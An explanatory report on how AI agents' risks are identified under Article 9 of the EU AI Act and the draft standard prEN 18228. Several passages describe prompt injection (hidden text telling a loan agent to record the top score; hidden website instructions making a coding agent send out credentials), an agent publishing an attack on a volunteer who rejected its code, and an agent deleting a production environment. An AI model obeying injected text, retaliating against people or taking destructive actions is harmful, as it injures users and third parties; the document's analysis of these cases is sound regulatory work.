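# Risk Management Systems for AI Agents: How Failures Are Identified, Assessed and Reduced When They Cannot All Be Listed in Advance

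## What a risk management system is and which AI agents must have one

A risk management system is the set of procedures, decisions and records a company uses to work out how its product could hurt people, reduce those dangers, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking for as long as the product is in use. Makers of machinery and medical devices have long worked this way. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for more dangerous AI systems, also requires risk management systems for AI used in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit and education.

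Some of these systems are now AI agents, which carry out whole tasks in steps that they choose themselves. Nobody can predict everything an agent will do, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it will fail. The Act requires the provider to deal with known or reasonably foreseeable risks and to keep looking for more, but it does not require a complete list. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

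### How an agent works

An AI agent works towards a goal over several steps with little human involvement, whereas a simple chatbot just responds to a question with text. An agent is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The developer connects this model to tools, which are outside software the agent can use, such as email, a database, a browser or a code interpreter.

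An AI agent runs in a loop. The model receives the goal, produces a plan or just a first step, and calls a tool. The tool's result is added to the text the model is working from, and the model uses that longer text to pick the next step. The loop ends when the agent has reached the goal, given up or handed the matter to a person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents change things outside themselves, by sending emails or altering records, and that they differ widely in how often they stop for human approval. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

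An imaginary clinic gives an agent access to its mailbox and appointment calendar and tells it to clear up next week's double bookings. The agent finds a patient who holds two slots, searches the mailbox for the patient's name and finds a message asking the clinic to cancel an appointment. The message is four months old and concerns a different appointment, but the agent cancels the later slot, sends a confirmation and moves on to the next double booking.

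The clinic had allowed every step. A tester who checked the mail search and the calendar tool separately would have found that both worked correctly. The failure came from the sequence of steps and from text that nobody on the design team had seen. It can also spread, because the confirmation is now in the mailbox, where the agent may find it next week and treat it as evidence that the patient wanted to cancel.

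Testing every sequence of tool calls is infeasible. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences, not counting variations in what it writes in each call or what results it gets back.

### From hazard to harm

Risk management has fixed terms for describing cases like the clinic's. Most of the definitions here follow the draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, whose opening pages appear in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*.

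A hazard is a potential source of harm. At the clinic, the hazard is an agent that can cancel appointments based on whatever text it finds. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, such as when a patient with a suspected tumour does not know that their scan has been cancelled. Harm is injury to a person's health or interference with a fundamental right. Here it would be the tumour growing for two months before a doctor looks at it. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system or one of its parts can fail to do what it should, such as acting on an out-of-date message.

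Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. A harm can be far less probable than the failure that causes it. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels one booking in 1,000, one in 50 of those is urgent, and staff or patients catch nine in ten of the urgent ones in time. Urgent treatment is then delayed for about one booking in 500,000. In the draft standard, the probability of harm likewise includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

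A failure mode does not always cause harm, and harm can occur when nothing has failed. The same failure mode is harmless when the cancelled appointment was a routine check-up that the patient can rebook. Under the draft, interference with a fundamental right counts as harm even without further damage. Looking at another person's private information without consent, for example, interferes with their right to privacy. A clinic agent that resolves every double booking correctly but opens medical letters it had no need to open may therefore already have caused harm, which a provider who looks only for malfunctions will miss.

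### Where the method comes from

Very little of this vocabulary was invented for AI. The definitions of hazard, hazardous situation, risk and residual risk (the risk that remains after the provider has acted to reduce it) come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. The draft also borrows from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which is the source of the risk management file (the records that the whole process produces).

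Guide 51's definition of harm includes damage to property and the environment. As iTeh Standards shows, prEN 18228 replaces both with interference with fundamental rights. Property damage still counts when it can lead to injury or to such interference. An agent that deletes a company's sales archive therefore causes no harm under the draft's definition unless people's health or rights suffer as a result.

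Companies easily confuse risk management for product safety with a different family of standards that is also called "risk management". ISO 31000, a general guide for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives. Under that definition, a hiring system that wrongly rejects older applicants is a risk because the company may lose a lawsuit or miss out on a good employee. In product safety, the risk is to the rejected applicant, and it is serious even if the company loses no money.

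ISO/IEC 42001 belongs mostly to the organisational family, though it also has companies assess effects on individuals and society. It describes a management system for AI, and a company can have an outside body certify that it has one. According to *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026), such a system covers policy, roles, objectives and continuous improvement, while a companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, offers techniques for AI risk in line with ISO 31000. The certificate concerns the organisation and does not establish that a particular agent is acceptably safe. prEN 18228 expressly excludes the management of "risk faced by organizations" from its scope, so a certified provider still has to do the product-safety work.

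### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

Article 9 of the AI Act sets out the legal duty to have a risk management system. The European Commission's *Article 9*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, has ten short paragraphs.

The first obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. The second describes it as a continuous, iterative process over the system's whole life cycle, with regular review and updating, and sets out four steps:

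- (a) The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has specified, including its context and conditions.
- (b) The provider estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse here means use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.
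- (c) The provider evaluates other risks that come to light in data from monitoring the system after release.
- (d) The provider adopts measures to address the risks found in step (a).

The wording leaves a gap for misuse. Step (a) covers only the intended purpose, misuse first appears in step (b), and step (d) refers back only to step (a). Read literally, the steps would require a provider to estimate the risks of misuse without having identified them, and would require no measures against them. Paragraph 5 makes that reading hard to defend, because it refers to eliminating or reducing the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes all the steps. This matters for agents because so many of their failures come from unplanned contact with other people's systems and texts. How far a provider must foresee such failures is disputed.

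Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. This presumably excludes the effect of hiring software on the number of jobs for recruiters. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how measures taken under the Act's various requirements interact, including those on data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For instance, keeping full logs of an agent's steps makes the agent easier to oversee, but the logs may contain a good deal of personal data.

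Paragraph 5 requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system to be acceptable. The overall risk needs its own test because many small risks can add up. Article 9 does not set how much risk is acceptable. Paragraph 5 also lists the kinds of measures to consider, starting with design, and requires the provider to consider what knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

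Under paragraph 6, the provider tests the system to find the right measures and to ensure that it performs consistently and complies with the Act's requirements. Paragraph 7 allows testing in real-world conditions. Paragraph 8 calls for testing at any suitable point in development, and always before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. Such thresholds suit agents because an agent given the same task twice may take two different routes, so one successful run proves little. The provider has to state in advance what share of runs must succeed, or how rare a given failure must be.

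Providers must consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups (paragraph 9). Providers that already run a risk management process under another EU law may make this one part of it (paragraph 10), so a medical device maker, for example, need not keep two sets of files.

### The draft standard prEN 18228

Article 9 sets out what a provider must achieve but leaves most of the method open. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the method. These are European standards written at the Commission's request, in this case by the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A provider may instead show compliance some other way.

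The standard for Article 9 will be prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft). The draft is 71 pages long, and 15 of those pages are definitions. Its contents list follows the classic product-safety sequence, and its clauses correspond to Article 9 roughly as follows.

| Task | Article 9 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria for acceptable risk | paragraph 5, by implication | clause 4.4 |
| Identify hazards and hazardous situations | 2(a) | clause 6.2 |
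| Estimate the risks | 2(b) | clause 6.3 |
| Compare them with the criteria | 2(b) | clause 7 |
| Test | 6 to 8 | clause 8 |
| Reduce the risks and verify the measures | 2(d), 4 and 5 | clause 9 |
| Judge the overall residual risk | 5 | clause 10 |
| Collect and act on information from use | 2(c) | clause 12 |

Clause 4 covers the groundwork for the analysis, including the duties of top management, the competence of staff, a risk management plan and the risk management file. To identify risks under clause 6.2, the provider starts from the intended purpose and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, then considers the characteristics of the system that bear on risk, and then looks for hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. Placing misuse under identification closes the gap in the wording of Article 9. The draft adds the "risk scenario" between the hazard and the hazardous situation,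 and for an agent it is a natural place to describe a sequence of steps like the clinic's.

AI agents have no special category. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the drafts of January 2026, report that providers must consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness during operation when they identify its risk-related characteristics. They also cite a report by the Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded that the technical standards in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The standards were unfinished when the Future Society made this forecast, and the text of prEN 18228 can still change.

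The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk. It reasonably sets no acceptable levels itself, because the same document has to cover both exam-marking software and parts of a power grid. Galisai (2026), in a white paper on European AI standards, argues that general standards should set the process and the form of the evidence, while separate profiles for each sector should set the thresholds. Without such profiles, two companies selling near-identical hiring agents could both follow prEN 18228 while tolerating quite different rates of wrongful rejection.

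This freedom has limits. According to iTeh Standards, the draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so a company's own appetite for risk does not determine it. One annex covers how to set criteria for fundamental rights, and another covers the objective evidence behind criteria in general. The order of the clauses also helps, because a provider who sets the limit after seeing the test results can always set it just above them.

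The standard is late. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished the draft, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. The draft went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. In Germany, the public comment period runs from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

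CEN and CENELEC appear to have announced no result by early December 2026. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that delayed AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry, which may help to meet that date. Comments made during the enquiry would then wait for the next version. If prEN 18228 skips the vote, objections that its treatment of agents is too thin will not change the first edition.

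A published standard creates the presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and its reference has appeared in the Official Journal. EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard to have completed this process so far. It covers quality management systems, the organisation-wide procedures of companies that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists its adoption by CEN-CENELEC on 12 July 2026 and its citation taking effect on 14 October, about three months later. At that pace, a risk management standard published at the end of March 2027 would gain legal effect around the start of July, five months before the first duties begin. Providers who wait for it will have little time, and those already developing agents will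 need a risk analysis sooner. The draft risk management standard also includes another unfinished standard, on logging, transparency and human oversight, in its requirements.

### Which agents must have one, and from when

Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview classes most AI systems as limited, minimal or no risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU product-safety law already covers, or a safety component of one, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. With narrow exceptions, a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and some systems for education and biometric identification.

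The Act does not define "agent", but Nannini and colleagues argue that every agent meets the definition of an AI system, and that its legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design hardly matters, since most agents share the same pattern of a language model calling tools. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is therefore high-risk, while one that writes and tests code ordinarily is not. A finance agent that only processes invoices is not high-risk either, but becomes so if the provider extends it to assessing people's creditworthiness.

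This classification is based on purpose, which is an imperfect guide to danger. The clinic's booking agent could delay a cancer diagnosis, but it would probably fall outside both routes because arranging appointments is office work. A risk management system under Article 9 would then be voluntary for its provider.

Where the duty applies, it falls on the provider of the agent. That company has often built the agent on someone else's general-purpose AI model, a model able to perform many different tasks. Under one chapter of the Act, the model's provider is responsible for the model. Under another, which contains Article 9, the agent's provider is responsible for the finished system. The agent's provider must therefore meet its own duty even if the model it bought came with good safety documentation.

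None of these duties is in force yet. EU legislators postponed them, partly because the standards were missing, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI), dated 8 July 2026. According to the European Parliament, the rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A recruitment agent falls under the earlier date.

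### Other laws and frameworks

Other laws apply to all AI agents, whether or not the agents are high-risk. Three of these are product laws.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, design the product accordingly and deal with vulnerabilities after sale, whether or not the product is high-risk under the AI Act. These duties apply to many ordinary agents, though they may not apply to one that a company offers purely as an online service. The law focuses on security, so it does little to address an agent that causes damage with no attacker involved, as the clinic's did. Its standards are also at an early stage, with the first published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

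The General Product Safety Regulation applies to consumer products that no more specific EU safety law covers. Businesses may sell only safe products, and when judging safety they must consider a product's learning and predictive functions. The regulation protects consumers' health and safety, and leaves discrimination and most privacy harms to other laws. It is less clear how far it applies to software sold without a physical product.

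The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective agent can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also covers damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination on its own, so a candidate whom an agent rejects unfairly would have to sue under other rules. The directive does not require a risk management process, but a company that expects to defend its product in court has a reason to keep good records of one.

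In the United States, the best-known guide is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Irigoyen and colleagues describe its four functions: govern (assign oversight and accountability), map (establish the context and who is affected), measure (assess likelihood and impact) and manage (treat the risks and monitor them). NIST has added a profile for generative AI, which covers problems such as invented facts and harmful content. Much of the work overlaps with Article 9 of the AI Act, so a provider can reuse it, but adopting the framework does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

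## Which failures count as reasonably foreseeable

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to deal with "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of its system, but the Act does not define when a risk is known or reasonably foreseeable. It defines only reasonably foreseeable misuse, which under Article 3(13) is use outside the intended purpose that can arise from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems. This definition is circular because it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour.

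Because the definition mentions other AI systems, it covers much of an agent's routine work, such as exchanging messages with another company's agent. "Reasonably foreseeable" more plausibly applies to these interactions as well as to human behaviour. The grammar also allows it to apply only to human behaviour, but then any misuse that resulted from contact with another system would count as foreseeable, however surprising.

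### What the Act asks providers to foresee

The Act's preamble helps a little. Its numbered paragraphs, called recitals, are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The recital on risk management, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 65*, covers misuse reasonably expected from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the particular system's characteristics and use. It also covers risks from the interaction between a system and its environment, which for an agent includes every web page and message it reads.

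The draft standard prEN 18228 repeats the Act's definition and adds two notes, which explain that the behaviour of all types of users is relevant and that misuse can be intentional or unintentional (iTeh Standards).

Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess people who apply for loans. The agent reads their bank statements, queries a credit register, records a score and sends messages. A bank employee might intentionally misuse the agent to look into the finances of a prospective tenant. Another might misuse it unintentionally by assessing business loans with it, wrongly assuming that the provider designed it for them.

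An applicant might also hide a line of white text in a bank statement, telling the agent to record the highest score. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content the agent reads, which the agent follows as if it came from its user. Such an attack is less clearly misuse in the Act's sense, because the bank is using the agent as the provider intended and the applicant is not using it in the ordinary sense.

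The label matters because Article 9, read literally, requires measures only against the risks of proper use found under step (a). The hidden text endangers a bank that is using the agent properly, so it falls under step (a) and the provider must act on it even under this reading. The employee's snooping falls only under step (b), so the literal reading would not require measures against it. Under Recital 65, however, providers should also mitigate the risks of foreseeable misuse, which supports the broader reading based on paragraph 5. The gap left by the literal reading matters less for agents because many of their characteristic failures happen during proper use.

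Under Recital 65, a provider does not have to give the system extra training to resist misuse, although the recital encourages this where necessary. The bank agent's provider could instead restrict the agent to the files of people with an open loan application. The instructions for use should also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks.

Under Article 9(3), supplying technical information counts as a way to reduce a risk, so a provider cannot leave a risk out of the analysis just because it has no technical fix. If the provider cannot reliably block hidden text, it can still tell the bank to have a person check any score that the applicant's income does not support.

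### How hard a provider has to look

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) proposes definitions for the terms that the Act leaves open. A risk is known if the harm has already occurred or is certain to occur. It counts as known if the provider could find this out with reasonable effort, since otherwise a company could escape its duty by not looking. A risk is foreseeable if the harm has not yet occurred but someone can already identify it.

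Providers need to know when they have looked hard enough for possible failures, while the public needs protection from companies that cause serious harm and then call it unforeseeable. Schuett suggests that providers should look harder when the possible impact is greater, so that they would find it extremely difficult to claim that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. To apply this rule, a provider needs to know roughly how severe a harm would be before it has found the ways the harm could happen. It can do this by starting from the worst outcomes and working backwards to their possible causes.

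Schuett wrote about the Commission's 2021 proposal, which referred to "foreseeable" risks. The final Act says "reasonably foreseeable", which fits a rule based on proportionate effort. No court has tested the rule, because Article 9 does not apply yet.

### Faroldi's objection

Schuett's rule assumes that a provider who looks harder for risks will eventually find enough of them. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) argues that this assumption fails for agents. Faroldi says product-style risk assessment depends on a stable intended purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and usable estimates of probability and severity. On this account, a sufficiently general agent undermines all three, and better data or more careful testing will not restore them.

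A general agent's purpose is hard to define because, as Faroldi points out, people value the agent for doing whatever they need. "Helping users" is too broad a purpose to identify particular risks from, and anything narrower would misdescribe the product. The bank's agent doesn't have this problem, because Annex III makes it high-risk for one specific use and the analysis can be based on that use.

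Reasonably foreseeable failures are harder to identify for a general-purpose assistant. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Under these, a general-purpose AI system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer does not help if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider that leaves the purpose open might therefore have to analyse every area in Annex III, including hiring, credit and education. Faroldi's point holds in that case, but the guidelines also give the provider a strong reason to narrow the purpose.

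If a customer turns a general agent into a credit assessor, the customer becomes the provider of the new high-risk system. Under the Act as amended in 2026, the original provider must then tell the customer about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system this way.

Faroldi contrasts the few ways people can misuse a coffee machine with the possible behaviours of a coding agent, which approach "whatever is computable" and include combinations that the agent discovers for itself, so nobody can list them all. But people can misuse a coffee machine in countless ways too, if every spill and every wet hand counts separately. Engineers keep the list short by grouping these possibilities into scalds, electric shocks and fires. Faroldi's objection therefore depends on whether anyone can group an agent's failures in the same way.

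On probability, Faroldi argues that an agent's own actions change how likely later harms are. The clinic's agent did this when it left a mistaken confirmation in the mailbox, where the agent might later read it as evidence. An estimate made before release can therefore go out of date. Article 9 already requires providers to keep reviewing their analysis, so this premise fails only when the odds change faster than the provider can remeasure them.

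### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Courts faced a similar problem long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a canvas tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. Nobody could have been expected to predict an explosion, but the House of Lords held that the boy could claim compensation because a child burning himself on an unattended lamp was a foreseeable kind of accident. The exact way it happened did not matter.

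By the same reasoning, the provider of the bank's agent can foresee that some applicants will receive a wrong score, and it need not predict the steps that lead to one. *Hughes* is a British case about compensation and has no authority over the AI Act, but it shows that a legal system can require people to foresee harm without requiring them to list every way it could happen.

The foreseeability test also leaves open how broadly to describe the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a lid slid into a vat of molten chemicals. The foreseeable splash did no damage, but shortly afterwards a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. The English Court of Appeal refused compensation because it regarded an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, although a splash could also have burned him. An agent's provider could likewise make most failures look unforeseeable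 by describing them narrowly enough.

Article 9 also requires prevention, whereas *Hughes* concerned who should pay afterwards. A provider who knows only that applicants may receive wrong scores does not know which part of the agent to change. That knowledge is enough when a safeguard can block the harm directly. If a person checks every refusal, for example, the safeguard works the same way whether the error came from hidden text, a misread statement or something nobody has thought of. A leak of confidential data is harder to block this way, because the data can leave through any channel the agent can write to.

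Sometimes the kind of harm is itself unexpected. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, describe an agent that offered a contribution to a software project in February 2026. When a volunteer rejected it, the agent wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. A company assessing a coding agent before then would have considered bad code and deleted files, but probably not damage to a stranger's reputation.

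### Listing actions instead of sequences

A provider can also identify foreseeable failures from the actions an agent can take. The bank's agent has four actions, which it can arrange into more than a million ten-step sequences. The provider can avoid examining those sequences by asking what would happen if the agent took each action at the wrong moment, with the wrong content or concerning the wrong person. That makes twelve questions, and the answers do not depend on what led up to the action. Checking every ordered pair of actions, such as reading a statement and then sending a message, adds only sixteen cases.

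This method would have caught some serious failures. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. The reasons for the deletion may have been hard to predict, but any list of what such an agent can do would include deletion.

Listing an agent's actions works less well when the harm comes from a pattern of actions. Gardhouse and colleagues imagine an attacker who hijacks an agent that gives people advice about money or health. Each suggestion looks helpful, but over time the agent steers the user by choosing what to emphasise and when. The list would include only "give advice", and an inspector who read any single message would find nothing wrong with it.

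Listing an agent's actions in advance also fails when the agent can write and run its own code, because the single entry "run code" covers every possible program. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study based on 177,000 agent tools, notes that attackers exploited general-purpose tools for executing code in a 2025 cyber-espionage operation. It also warns that coding agents can build new tools for other agents, possibly faster than people can oversee them. A list of actions written at release would then soon be out of date.

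The provider can make failures somewhat easier to foresee by limiting what the code can reach. A program with no network connection and only a copy of the data can do little damage, whatever it computes. The provider then lists the systems the program can reach, and the reliability of that analysis depends on how well the barrier confines the program.

### Narrow deployments

Faroldi accepts that product-style assessment can work for agents in sufficiently constrained settings, such as a coding agent confined to an isolated development environment or a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol. An assessor can estimate how often such agents will break defined constraints. The disagreement is therefore mainly about general agents, whereas many of the agents to which Article 9 applies have one fairly specific job.

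Even when an agent has a specific job, its failures may be hard to foresee. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude lost money in the first month, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system was then tried at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

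The job was the same in both places, but the customers were different. For Faroldi's premises to hold, a provider would also have to restrict whom the agent deals with, which is impossible for an agent that answers the public. Trying to talk a shopkeeper into a bargain is readily predictable human behaviour, even if Gardhouse and colleagues are right to conclude that the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods customers used. After the first month, such bargaining was also a known cause of failure.

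For general agents, Faroldi proposes something closer to how the law governs people. The law sets rules and expects people to understand and follow them, rather than assigning each person an intended purpose and listing their likely misuses. Developers would build agents that treat legal rules as reasons for action. But Faroldi concedes that observers cannot reliably tell whether an agent has accepted a rule or is only complying with it for now. A provider could therefore hardly rely on that acceptance to show that the agent's residual risk is acceptable.

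Fina's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, written for the same research centre, repeats the three-part criticism and proposes scoring each risk by how it relates to an agent's autonomy, real-world impact, goals and generality. The scores may help a provider set priorities, but only identified risks can be scored, so the method does not solve the problem of foreseeing them.

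### What Article 9 still leaves out

Gardhouse and colleagues take a middle position. They consider Article 9 a better fit for agents than the Act's accuracy requirement, which depends on each task having a correct answer. Article 9 applies throughout a system's life, and agents often fail only once they are in use. Their example is German petrol stations, where researchers found pricing software colluding to raise margins at drivers' expense. An assessor examining one station's software before release could easily have found nothing wrong.

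They object that paragraph 3 does not adequately address harms from real-world interactions that providers did not foresee, because it confines Article 9 to risks that providers can reduce by technical means.

This combines two separate limits. The first analysis misses a harm that nobody predicted, but step (c) brings it in once monitoring reveals it. Schuett reads the proposal the same way, even for misuse that was unforeseeable at the start. Paragraph 3 then excludes the harm only if the provider cannot reasonably do anything about it. A provider of pricing software could probably limit how its product responds to rivals' prices, so the petrol station case would still be covered. However, a continuous process does not help anyone harmed before monitoring detects the problem.

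The objection is stronger for harms that arise only from the combined actions of many agents. *How are AI agents used?* raises the possibility that agents could flood government websites or emergency phone lines designed for people, though it considers such risks mostly theoretical so far. If thousands of companies' agents each made a few calls, limiting any one of them would barely reduce the total. Each provider could plausibly conclude that the risk was outside paragraph 3.

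The bank, as the deployer, may decide which tools its agent can use and what permissions it has, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act demands comparatively little of deployers. The provider therefore also has to foresee the bank's choices.

### The search procedure in the Code of Practice

Article 9 does not specify how providers should search for risks. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a more detailed procedure for a different group, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is risk specific to the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the Act.

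| Measure | What the model provider does |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | Identifies systemic risks |
| 2.2 | Develops scenarios in which each risk could materialise |
| 3.1 | Gathers relevant information that is not tied to the model |
| 3.2 | Evaluates the model, including by open-ended testing |
| 3.3 | Works out the pathways by which the risk could lead to harm |
| 3.4 | Estimates the probability and severity of the harm |
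| 3.5 | Monitors the model after release |

Measure 2.1 requires every provider to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires the provider to compile its own list of further risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

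To compile that list, the provider uses information gathered under Measure 3.1, for which the Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts and ordinary people. It also uses what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It then examines the nature of each risk, such as how fast it could materialise and whether anyone could reverse the damage, and its possible sources. The Code's appendix lists several features of agents among these sources, including access to tools, little human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. The provider keeps the risks that turn out to be systemic.

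Faroldi objects that the Code, like the Act, still relies on providers to foresee harms and puts the burden on assessment before release. The first objection is fair, but the second is only partly right, because monitoring data and incidents feed back into Measure 2.1. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment.

The Code offers little protection to the bank's loan applicants. An unfair refusal is serious for the applicant, but it is not a systemic risk, so the model's provider may drop it from the list. The Code does ask model providers to take account of the software that others may integrate the model into, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the Commission's AI Office to clarify what that requires when the software is an agent. The model's provider does not know which tools the bank's agent will have, and the agent's provider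 may know little about how the model behaves.

An agent's provider could still use Measure 2.1 voluntarily and leave out the test for systemic risk. The records would be good evidence that the provider had made a reasonable effort to look for foreseeable failures.

The two groups may still face different standards. The Code asks for methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Draft prEN 18228 uses the same phrase to mean generally accepted good practice, which need not include research still at an experimental stage. A failure that only an experimental test would reveal could therefore be foreseeable for the model's developer but not for the company that built an agent on it.

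### How one company's failure becomes foreseeable for all

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case, published by the security firm PromptArmor in November 2025, in which instructions hidden in a website led Google's coding agent Antigravity to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out. Under Schuett's test, a risk is known once a relevant entry appears in an incident database or a public report attracts significant media attention, whether or not the provider has read the entry or report.

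The bank's agent writes no software, but like the agent in the Antigravity case, it reads text written by strangers, has access to confidential information and can send that information elsewhere. After that case, the bank agent's provider could hardly call hidden text in a bank statement unforeseeable. The case would matter much less for an agent that reads only its own company's files.

A published failure also affects systems that are already in use. Article 9 requires regular review, so an analysis that was reasonable in October 2025 may have been inadequate by December. Step (c) of the article mentions only data from the provider's own monitoring, but other companies' failures are covered by the word "known" in step (a). The Code of Practice is more explicit: under Measure 1.3, model providers must reassess their whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses involving their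 own or similar models suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable.

Under Recital 65, measures should reflect the state of the art, so a provider may know about a published attack for which the only promising defence is still experimental. The provider would then have to use the protections that exist, warn the deployer and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

All this depends on companies reporting what goes wrong. A provider that finds a new failure in its own logs has to deal with it, but if it doesn't disclose the failure, its competitors cannot learn of it with reasonable effort. If the same failure then harms a competitor's customer, that competitor may still be able to call it unforeseeable.

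## Describing the agent: purpose, tools, permissions and responsible companies

The first working step of the analysis is to list the actions an agent can take and describe what the agent is for and whom it affects. The provider needs this list to assess what would happen if each action went wrong. Gaps in the list affect every later step. If the provider does not know that the agent can open a file, for example, it will not test whether the agent leaks that file.

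The example from here on is a recruitment agent. A software company (the provider) builds it on another company's general-purpose AI model and sells it to employers (the deployers). The agent reads job applications, searches the web for candidates' published work, ranks the candidates, and sends emails and calendar invitations.

### What the description contains

The description starts with the intended purpose, which has to be specific enough to exclude some uses. The recruitment agent's purpose is to rank applicants for advertised office jobs and arrange interviews with the highest-ranked ones, under the supervision of a trained recruiter. The recruiter can change the ranking, and people conduct the interviews and decide whom to hire. This purpose excludes assessing existing employees for promotion or dismissal.

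The description should also cover the agent's tools and permissions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Two agents may use the same email tool, but one may need approval for every email while the other sends them freely, so the description has to cover approvals as well as tools.

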